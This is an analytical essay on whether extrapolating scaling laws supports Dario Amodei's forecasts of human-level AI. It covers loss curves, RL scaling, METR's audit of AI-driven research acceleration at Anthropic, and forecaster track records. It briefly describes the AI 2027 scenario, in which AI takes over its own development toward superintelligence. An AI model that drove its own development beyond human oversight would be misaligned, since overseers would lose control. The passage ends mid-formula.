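Under the 2020 law, each further 11% cut in loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before. A company that added the same amount of compute every year would soon see almost no improvement. Going from one unit of compute to two lowers the loss by 3.4%, but going from ten to eleven lowers it by only 0.5%. To keep loss falling by a steady percentage, the company has to multiply its compute every year. OpenAI numbered its GPT models by such multiples. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes a staff member explaining that each whole number in the series stood for a hundredfold increase in compute.

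When Amodei speaks of "just extrapolating the simple curve", he is extrapolating two curves. One is the regular improvement of models as the inputs to training grow. The other is the growth of those inputs, which depends on investors, chip factories and power stations, and which no law of machine learning guarantees. If a training run costs $1 billion, three tenfold increases in compute at constant prices would raise the cost to $1 trillion and lower the loss by 29%.

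But prices change, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. To measure the gains from better methods, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of each year's public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, which is nearly a doubling of efficiency every year.

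The doubling may not carry over to the largest runs. Those experiments used 10^19 operations, less than 1/50,000 of what Gopher used, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text.

Revenue can also pay for growing inputs for a while. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had risen about tenfold a year since 2023, but that "obviously that curve can't go on forever", since the economy is only so large. His forecast therefore depends on human-level models arriving before the spending stops growing.

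### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei's confidence is older than the scaling laws, and it covers more than language models. He told Patel that in 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and that he still held the same view. (He also recalled that GPT-1 had just come out, which happened in June 2018, so the document may be a little younger than he remembers.) At the time, researchers were pursuing robotics, reasoning and game-playing systems such as AlphaGo as largely separate projects. Amodei's hypothesis was that clever techniques mattered very little in any of them, and that only a few things did:

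1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, and how broad a range it covers
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that "can scale to the moon", such as predicting text or achieving a goal
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers in the calculation stable so that the compute flows smoothly.

Amodei pointed out that the computer scientist Rich Sutton made essentially the same case a couple of years later in an essay called "The Bitter Lesson".

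Patel and Han's results fit the hypothesis fairly well, since data is on Amodei's list and accounted for most of the gain. Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design was unimportant, because much of it made large runs possible by keeping calculations stable or preventing clusters from running out of memory. But those functions are close to the last two items on Amodei's list.

Amodei said he had hardly seen anything out of line with the hypothesis, but the list is so broad that it is hard to think of many discoveries that would be. Developers now train classifiers to choose which web pages a model should learn from, and this clever work counts as data quality. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems changed what developers did with their compute, but it counts as another scalable objective. The clearest counterexample would be an ability that stayed out of reach while all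 seven factors increased, and was then achieved using an idea that was not on the list.

Paraphrasing what he took to be Sutton's present view, Patel said that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and custom-built exercises to learn Excel. If models need all that, he said, developers may be "scaling the wrong thing".

Amodei granted that there was "a genuine puzzle" in why pre-training takes trillions of tokens, far more than the number of words a person ever sees. (Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, over fifty years, would need about 450 such lifetimes to read a trillion words.) He guessed that it probably didn't matter. A model starts from random weights, whereas evolution has already wired a baby's brain, so pre-training is perhaps something between evolution and learning. Once trained, a model learns quickly from whatever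 is in its context window.

That reply explains why a model might need far more data than a child, but it doesn't show that more data will give the model everything evolution gave the child. For that claim, Amodei relies on the record of models generalising as their training broadened. This evidence is relevant, but it can't establish how far the generalisation goes.

### Does reinforcement learning follow a law?

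Amodei described RL to Kamath as a modification to scaling, "but not really very much". Patel was less sure. He said that in the early 2020s anyone could look up how loss improved over many orders of magnitude of compute, but that RL had "no publicly known scaling law".

Amodei answered that other companies had published results in which a model's score on mathematics contests was "log-linear" in how long they trained it, and that Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of tasks. In a log-linear relationship, each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points. If it adds ten points, going from 50% to 90% takes 10,000 times as much training. Equal improvements in pre-training also require exponentially increasing resources.

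It can't continue for ever, because no score exceeds 100%. The curve has to bend, and a published law with such a bend already existed when Patel spoke. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues had described it in October 2025, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, after experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Their curve has the form

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

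where R₀ is the model's success rate before RL, R_max is the ceiling it approaches and C_mid is the compute at which it has covered half the distance. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and b is 1. At a tenth of C_mid it scores about 24%. Successive tenfold increases take it to 40%, then 56%, then just under 60%. Two of the three steps are equal, so someone who stopped measuring there would report a log-linear trend and have no warning of the third.

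Khatri and colleagues could predict the later part of a run of 100,000 processor-hours from its early part. They also found that the ceiling depended on the training recipe, while many other design choices affected only how quickly a model approached it. This is a real scaling law, so Patel's statement was too strong, but it describes one model trained on one kind of problem. No public evidence matched Amodei's claim about a wide variety of tasks, so listeners had to take his word for it.

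Later evidence confirms that RL adds a great deal to capability, but it doesn't provide the missing scaling law. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, had about the same pre-training loss as the earlier GPT-4o but a capability score of 149, compared with GPT-4o's 127. Lorica credits much of the difference to RL.

Epoch's general index of capabilities shows a similar pattern. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the slope for OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that the slope for Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Many people attribute the second change to AI agents helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same gain from RL a year later. If so, each company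 moved once to a steeper, fairly straight line.

A straight line over time supports Amodei's forecast, but it isn't a scaling law unless one knows how much RL compute went into each point. The amount also matters for the future, because a developer can increase RL compute tenfold fairly cheaply while it is a small part of the training budget. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase is as expensive as a tenfold increase in pre-training.

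### OpenAI's loss record

Public evidence on pre-training also became scarce after 2022, as companies stopped publishing their models' training losses. By early 2025 many observers thought the gains were ending. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that the approach "may be hitting a wall". Amodei told Patel a year later that pre-training was "continuing to give us gains", but outsiders had no good way to check this.

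OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own record on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so loss is the measure to track. OpenAI measures loss on its private codebase, which its models can't have memorised. According to *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff used to joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

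overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token, so it can be converted back into a typical probability. That probability was about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the mathematical model. A loss of 0.70, where Pachocki's range begins, corresponds to about 50%.

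Most of the improvement since GPT-4 came after February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it dropped further in the following nine months than in the preceding three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were nearly three years apart. Caputo's "wall" was a fair description of OpenAI's pre-training when he wrote, but improvement later sped up.

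The standard laws give no reason to expect such an acceleration. If compute grows by the same factor every year, a power law lowers the loss by the same percentage every year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last and the curve should flatten over time. If the curve instead became seven times steeper, either the inputs or the methods improved much faster than before, or the measurement is misleading.

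One explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of improvements. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed its problems and applied the research and chips it had accumulated in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model of about March 2026 in similar terms. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If the 2020 exponent of 0.05 applied to OpenAI's code, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute, or the equivalent in better methods. Over three and a half years, that is less than a threefold increase a year, which is unremarkable for this industry. The true exponent for OpenAI's code may well be different, and a floor under the loss would raise the figure, but the total fall still looks much more ordinary than its timing.

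Some of the curve's shape could come from how loss was measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so if the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to 0.96, which would hide two years of progress at the slow rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape may be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits there is little test data. The 2024 tokenizer change could have made the flat stretch look flatter, but would not by itself produce a steep fall two years later.

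A more basic limitation is that OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, while a scaling law relates loss to inputs. Raschka (2026) touches on this in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* when he wishes for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without knowing how much compute was used to train each model, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the 2026 models are further along the old curve or on a new and better one.

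The record supports the claim that scaling laws "keep working" only in the sense that pre-training was still producing gains, contrary to what some people thought. Amodei was right about this in February, when the steep part of OpenAI's curve had barely begun. But the standard laws gave no reason to expect progress to accelerate, so although the acceleration is excellent evidence that progress is fast, it is poor evidence that progress is predictable.

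Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, who was lead author on the 2020 paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Loss also fell over time on Anthropic's curve, so the gains from pre-training are not limited to one company.

### Running out of text

In the fixed-data example above, a developer who ran out of text could no longer buy much improvement at any price. Developers have already copied most of the useful parts of the internet. But the need for data grows more slowly than the compute budget. If model and data grow at the same rate, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times more text.

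In practice developers use more text than this. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so they train one for much longer than the 2022 formula recommends. Patel and Han put the excess at up to 100 times for the leading models, which would be about 2,000 tokens per weight, or 200 trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion weights. Stricter filtering leaves less text, so the model must train on the same text dozens of times, and it learns less from repeated text than it would from new text.

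Amodei responds to this by pointing to the data that models generate for themselves in RL, which helps most where a program can check the answers. Developers can also have models write text for pre-training, but Patel and Han did not test whether such text can enlarge a collection without harming the model. They write that if it can't, the main source of pre-training progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to think it can't.

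OpenAI's 2026 results are evidence against a wall in the near future, since its models' loss fell fastest just when the shortage should have been getting worse. But this evidence is narrow because OpenAI tests its models on code, which is the easiest kind of text for a model to generate and a program to check. A curve for history books or medical notes might look different.

### From loss to intelligence

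Amodei's chemical analogy goes straight from ingredients to intelligence, skipping the steps from loss to skill and from skill to intelligence. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and skill is success at tasks. Intelligence is whatever general capacity people mean when they say models are close to matching it. Amodei explained it to Kamath by listing skills, which makes the second step look smaller than it is.

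The first step is loose because most tokens are easy to predict, such as the closing bracket in a line of code, and only a few determine whether an answer is right. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has ten decisive tokens, and a model gets each of those right half the time. It will get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. If the probability at each decisive token rises to 90%, the model succeeds about a third of the time, yet its average loss over the whole text falls by only 0.006. A change that hardly shows on OpenAI's chart can therefore make a useless model useful. RL rewards the finished answer, so it acts directly on the tokens that matter.

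This is why scaling laws predict loss better than they predict the abilities people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, said of OpenAI's figures that "not one soul" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki says that groundbreaking mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, but he identified that figure afterwards. His expectation of "transformative capabilities" in the window below 0.70 is a forecast, although the phrase is vague enough to cover many outcomes.

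Loss can also be high in a capable model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a token that sometimes occurs. Nobody would build such a model by accident, but more realistic differences in data, tokens or training objective make it risky to compare losses between companies.

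The argument for still taking loss seriously is that it has tracked ability well within one company's series of models. One of the OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* said without qualification, "Lower test loss means greater intelligence". Raschka is struck by how well loss still correlates with the performance users perceive, even though it measures prediction rather than success at tasks. Kaplan claims only that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, and adds that it leaves out RL altogether.

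Leaving out RL makes loss a worse measure of progress, but doesn't weaken Amodei's forecast in the same way. GPT-4o and o3 show that ability can improve greatly while loss stays the same. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pre-trained models are already good enough for further RL and other later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, without any further drop in loss. If so, someone who watched only loss, the best-measured curve in the field, could see it flatten and wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

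## From a trend to a date

Amodei's closing advice to Kamath was to extend simple curves and accept the result, however odd. "It's almost like you can predict the future for free", he said, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He added that this takes some empirical knowledge and some intuition, and that people also go wrong by reasoning from pure logic.

A trend gives a date only if three further conditions hold. The curve must measure the quantity that matters, whatever has driven its rise must continue, and the forecaster must know what level on the curve corresponds to human-level AI.

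### Choosing the curve and marking the target

The radiologists Amodei mentioned to Kamath show how the first condition can fail. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted that AI would replace them. He was right about the trend in reading scans, which AI does better than radiologists, but they kept their jobs.

The choice of quantity matters within AI research too, because progress can be behind a forecast on one measure and ahead of it on another. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over its own development and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numbers in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. In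 November, however, the AI Futures Project calculated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months later.

The date also depends on the slope of the trend. *METR Time Horizons* compares three ways of extending METR's chart of the length of task that models can complete: the original doubling every seven months, the faster doubling every three and a half months seen since 2024, and a return from the faster rate to the slower one. Suppose models can now do tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and the target is tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year. That is 5.6 doublings, which would take 20 months at the fast rate and 40 at the slow one. According to the essay, the fast rate may be specific to coding, which AI companies have concentrated on.

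Deciding what time horizon counts as reaching the target is harder still. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. One of his reasons was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, without any new data. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) was looking for other methods, partly because it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponded to the target.

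### 50% in three years, 90% in ten

Amodei told Patel there was a 90% chance that the country of geniuses would arrive within ten years. He attributed half of the remaining 10% to disasters that could delay the field by a decade, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to verify. Later in the conversation he put the ten-year figure at "99%, 95%". He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

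These numbers are consistent with a constant yearly chance of arrival. At that constant rate, 50% after three years means about 21% a year and 90% after ten years. If the 50% applies to two years instead, the ten-year figure becomes 97%, close to his later one. Someone who could read the date off a curve would concentrate the probability around that date. Amodei's figures look more like those of a person who thinks arrival is quite likely in any given year but doesn't know which. He acknowledged this uncertainty in August 2023, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was "skeptical of any kind of precise mathematical or exponential prediction" and expected the details to be "a mess".

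Amodei reserved the 5% for unverifiable tasks, meaning work that no program can score during training. Nobody can score a plan for a Mars mission, for instance, until the mission has flown. He was almost certain that models would learn to do such work anyway.

Demis Hassabis gave this difficulty much more weight when the two men spoke at Davos in January 2026, in a session published by the World Economic Forum. He said that a chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction about it, which takes time. He also said that models could solve problems people had already posed, but that coming up with the question or the theory in the first place was "much much harder", and that there might be "one or two missing ingredients". He kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade.

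### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei leaned towards the early end of his range because of a feedback loop. At Davos he described building models that are good at coding and AI research, using them to produce the next generation sooner, and repeating. AI can't speed up every part of this, because factories still have to make the chips and training runs still take time. He could easily see the loop taking a few years to close, but found it very hard to see it taking longer.

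A month later he told Patel that coding models were giving "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with perhaps 5% six months before. Patel had two objections. If a good coding model helps a company build a better one, the company with the best coding model should pull ahead, yet the leading companies kept changing places. And in a prominent study, experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive.

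Amodei answered the first objection by saying that 5% had been too small to notice, and that other companies also used models like Anthropic's to write code. He answered the second by saying that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it saw the results every few months when it released a model. Researchers had meanwhile tried to repeat the study with newer tools. The programmers who expected the most from AI were now less willing to do tasks without it, so the new results probably understated the benefit.

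The method Amodei recommended to Kamath can be applied to his own two figures. If the speed-up kept tripling or quadrupling every six months, it would reach between 65% and 127% by October. His own guess at the sequence rose much more slowly: "10%, 20%, 25%, 40%".

In October METR was finishing an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports its central finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert that into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is near the bottom of the range that naive extrapolation gives. Their own elaborate model did worse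 than the extrapolation, because in August even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

Two remembered percentages are weak evidence for a curve, and METR didn't quite measure a company's overall speed-up. METR's figure is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders can do little to narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help other developers.

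Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger speedup for individual researchers. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from better methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra uses a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report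 about twelve.

Anthropic had been more guarded in public. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A factor of two matters because it is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it.

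### Amodei's forecasts since 2023

Amodei's record is better than his critics tend to acknowledge, though his wording makes it hard for him to be clearly wrong. In August 2023 he said that a model which seems "basically like a generally well educated human" over an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years". This came true within that time, as Patel later agreed. Amodei also warned, correctly so far, that such a model might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy, because employers need better than average skill and fitting a new tool into a company is slow and awkward.

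At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He later said the first prediction had come true "at least at some places", a restriction the original did not have. There is little evidence that it came true for programmers in general by September 2025.

Amodei has since stressed that writing 90% of the code is a much weaker achievement than doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish. If writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time and a model does nine tenths of it instantly, the job still takes 73% as long, so the engineer gets through about 1.4 times as much work. Patel compared such a model to a compiler, which already writes all the instructions a machine runs. But the gains rise steeply as AI's share of the whole task approaches 100%.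 Amodei told Kamath that someone who does only the last 5% of a task becomes twenty times as productive.

At Davos, Amodei thought models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end. The twelve months end in January 2027, and "most, maybe all" is vague enough that the outcome could easily be interpreted in his favour.

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has become about a year later in under two years. *Machines of Loving Grace* said in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it could also take much longer. A statement in February 2025 said "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly by 2030. A year later, Amodei told Patel that he had written in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", which is more definite than what the essay said. In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*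 (Amodei, 2026) forecast powerful AI if the scaling laws lasted "only a year or two longer", which points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Powerful AI could still arrive in 2027, but 2026 is nearly over and it has not arrived yet.

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The forecast runs until May 2030. Nothing close to it had happened by late 2026, and the evidence on young workers was mixed.

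One of Amodei's forecasts, about Anthropic's revenue, was too cautious. He told Patel that its tenfold annual growth would probably "bend somewhat" in 2026. Annualised revenue was then about $10 billion, and unbroken tenfold growth would have taken it to about $56 billion by the end of September. It was around $65 billion that month, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). CBS News gave one of its September clips of Amodei a title saying that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress.

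### What the technical sceptics expected

Some researchers doubt the inference because they think language models lack something that more scaling won't supply. Richard Sutton's criticism is awkward for Amodei because Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" makes much the same case as Amodei's hypothesis. In September 2025 Sutton called language models a dead end and expected systems that learn from their own experience to replace them.

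When Patel asked why models need custom-built exercises to learn programs such as Excel, Amodei answered that he expected broad practice to make models generalise, as broad text had done for GPT-2. The exercises, he said, aren't there to teach particular skills. Sutton expected something to replace language models, but he gave no deadline, so his prediction has not failed. The success of reinforcement learning supports part of it, since models gained a great deal from trial and error, but those gains came from adding trial and error to language models.

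Patel had argued for a year and a half that models' weak ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he stands by that argument but now expects superintelligence by 2030. One can accept Sutton's account of the problem and still expect AI researchers to solve it fairly soon. Kokotajlo thinks that limitations such as the need for enormous amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research.

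Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has offered a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

P = (1 − e)^n

If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has about a one in 22,000 chance. By this formula, long pieces of reasoning should almost always fail. Its weak points are the assumptions that errors are "independent" and that each one ruins the answer "irretrievably". A model can notice a mistake and go back, and a program can reject a faulty step and make the model try again, which is how 17 million lines of checked proof became possible. LeCun was right that success falls as tasks get longer, as METR's curves show, but it has fallen far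 more slowly than his formula suggests.

He also thought that text leaves out too much of the physical world. In January 2022 he said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, models were answering questions about this correctly. In January 2025 he forecast that the current kind of model had three to five years left, and that time has not yet passed.

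In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that neural networks were unreliable and needed to be combined with symbolic methods, meaning programs that follow explicit logical rules. Progress did not stall, and his judgement about mathematics was worse. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the progress of 2026, and that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus has a better case on combining methods, because the proof-checkers that made the mathematical results trustworthy are symbolic programs. One of the tests he proposed in 2022 for AI by 2029, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, still looks hard.

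A more general doubt is that each time models overcome one obstacle, another appears. Models learned to converse, but that turned out not to be enough for office work. Then they learned to code, and people pointed to judgement and learning on the job as the remaining obstacles. This is a fair summary of several years, and Amodei's 2023 caveats anticipated some of it. But sometimes the expected obstacle doesn't appear. Todd expected a gap between hard mathematics problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea, and he put the chance of AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize ones by December 2027 at 7%. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The doubt is also too easy to maintain if nobody has to name the next obstacle before models reach it.

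### Panels, surveys and individual forecasters

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a Millennium Prize-type problem was around 2054. In August 2025, he predicted on the LEAP forecasting panel that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, by the end of 2026. His prediction was higher than most of the panel's, but the actual score was 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that in April. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected slower progress than the AI experts did.

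The heads of AI companies, by contrast, expected progress slightly too soon. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months. If the same factor of one to three applied to Amodei's hunch of one to two years, the country of geniuses would arrive between early 2027 and early 2032. But errors in long forecasts may not follow the same pattern as errors in short ones. Most of the forecasters who expected slower progress were also right that there would be no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

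Specialists who follow the data daily also underestimated progress. In January, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but she soon decided that was too low. In February, agents were already writing web browsers and compilers, very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

The forecasts below concern different events, so some of the disagreement is only apparent.

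| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011, repeated in 2023 | Human-level AI | About 50% by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | Country of geniuses | 50% in one to three years; at least 90% in ten |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over all its human researchers | Likely during 2027 |
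| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | The same AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Legg's forecast is the purest example of predicting the future by extending a trend. He based it largely on the growth of computing power, before there were any notable language models, and fifteen years later it is in the middle of the range of forecasts.

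The November forecasts are less independent than they look, because Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest reason they changed their minds, and other forecasters were also reacting to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but thinks some people are overreacting, and asks why they needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. All of these dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Amodei himself proposed a slowdown in September, hoping for "an extra year or two", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

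### Why Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

Kokotajlo and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed their forecasts in November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They mostly agree about what models can do today, but disagree about what happens when AI improves AI while the supply of chips stays fixed. Better AI would use those chips more efficiently for research, which would produce still better AI. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this to continue through many orders of magnitude, and gives it a 10–20% chance in the next three years. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

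Suppose AI doubles the efficiency of research methods in one year. Each doubling makes the AI a better researcher, which speeds up the next doubling, but also uses up the easier discoveries, which slows it down. If the speedup is slightly stronger, so that each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If the slowdown is slightly stronger, so that each takes 20% more time, ten doublings take 26 years, even though the first year looks the same in both cases.

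The pace of discovery also depends on chips. Cotra weighted labour and experiments equally, so in her calculation ten times the labour on the same chips makes discovery about 3.2 times as fast. If labour gets only a quarter of the weight, the same increase makes it 1.8 times as fast. Nobody has measured these weights well, and researchers who agree on every published benchmark but favour different weights can differ by more than ten years on when they expect full automation.

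This is why Erdil can give a 20% chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029 and still have a median of 2040 for full automation. By the end of 2027, he expects AI to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then. The time between the next few doublings would help a lot to settle this disagreement, but METR's range for Anthropic's present acceleration, from 1.1 to 2.9, is too wide to show how that time is changing.

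## Why capable models may change the economy slowly

Amodei expects a delay between the arrival of human-level AI and the change in how people live and work. His tsunami comparison leaves out this delay, because a tsunami floods the town as soon as it reaches the shore. He told Patel that he saw two fast exponentials, one in the capability of the models and another, "downstream of that", in their diffusion through the economy. He expected AI to diffuse much faster than earlier technologies, "but not infinitely fast".

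Even the growth in capability may not look much like a wave. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), a team at MIT FutureTech, contrasted "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a small set of tasks, with "rising tides", in which it improves more steadily across a broad range. They asked workers to evaluate AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. The more than 17,000 evaluations gave substantial evidence of rising tides and little of crashing waves. Steady, broad improvement gives people more warning, but it also affects most kinds of office work at about the same time.

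### Willing customers and slow purchases

Amodei's main example of slow diffusion was Claude Code, which a single developer can start using at once. In a large company, lawyers have to review the contract, the security and compliance teams have to approve the tool, and someone has to set it up for everybody. Leaders may have to justify spending $50 million, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. Old software may also need rewriting, which Amodei said a model can do, but only if someone tells it to. Start-ups therefore adopt a new product many months before "a large enterprise that does food sales".

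His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, similarly attributes slow adoption to "human reasons", including slow procurement and uncertainty about what a company would use the models for (The Decoder, *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*).

Amodei thought that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the country of geniuses by one or two years. He said the delay could be as long as five years, but doubted it would be. He also found it hard to imagine the trillions not arriving before 2030. But if the country of geniuses took three years to arrive and the revenue took another five, the trillions would arrive in 2034. His economic forecast is therefore much less certain than his technological one, because it depends on both delays being short.

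Some benefits would take longer still. Amodei pointed out that it took a year and a half to get the COVID vaccine to everyone after scientists had it, and that polio still exists decades after its vaccine was invented. He expected most uses of AI to spread more easily than those vaccines.

### Amdahl's law

Amodei gave Kamath a more general reason for delay when they discussed the future of India's IT companies. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain from speeding up part of a process:

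S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

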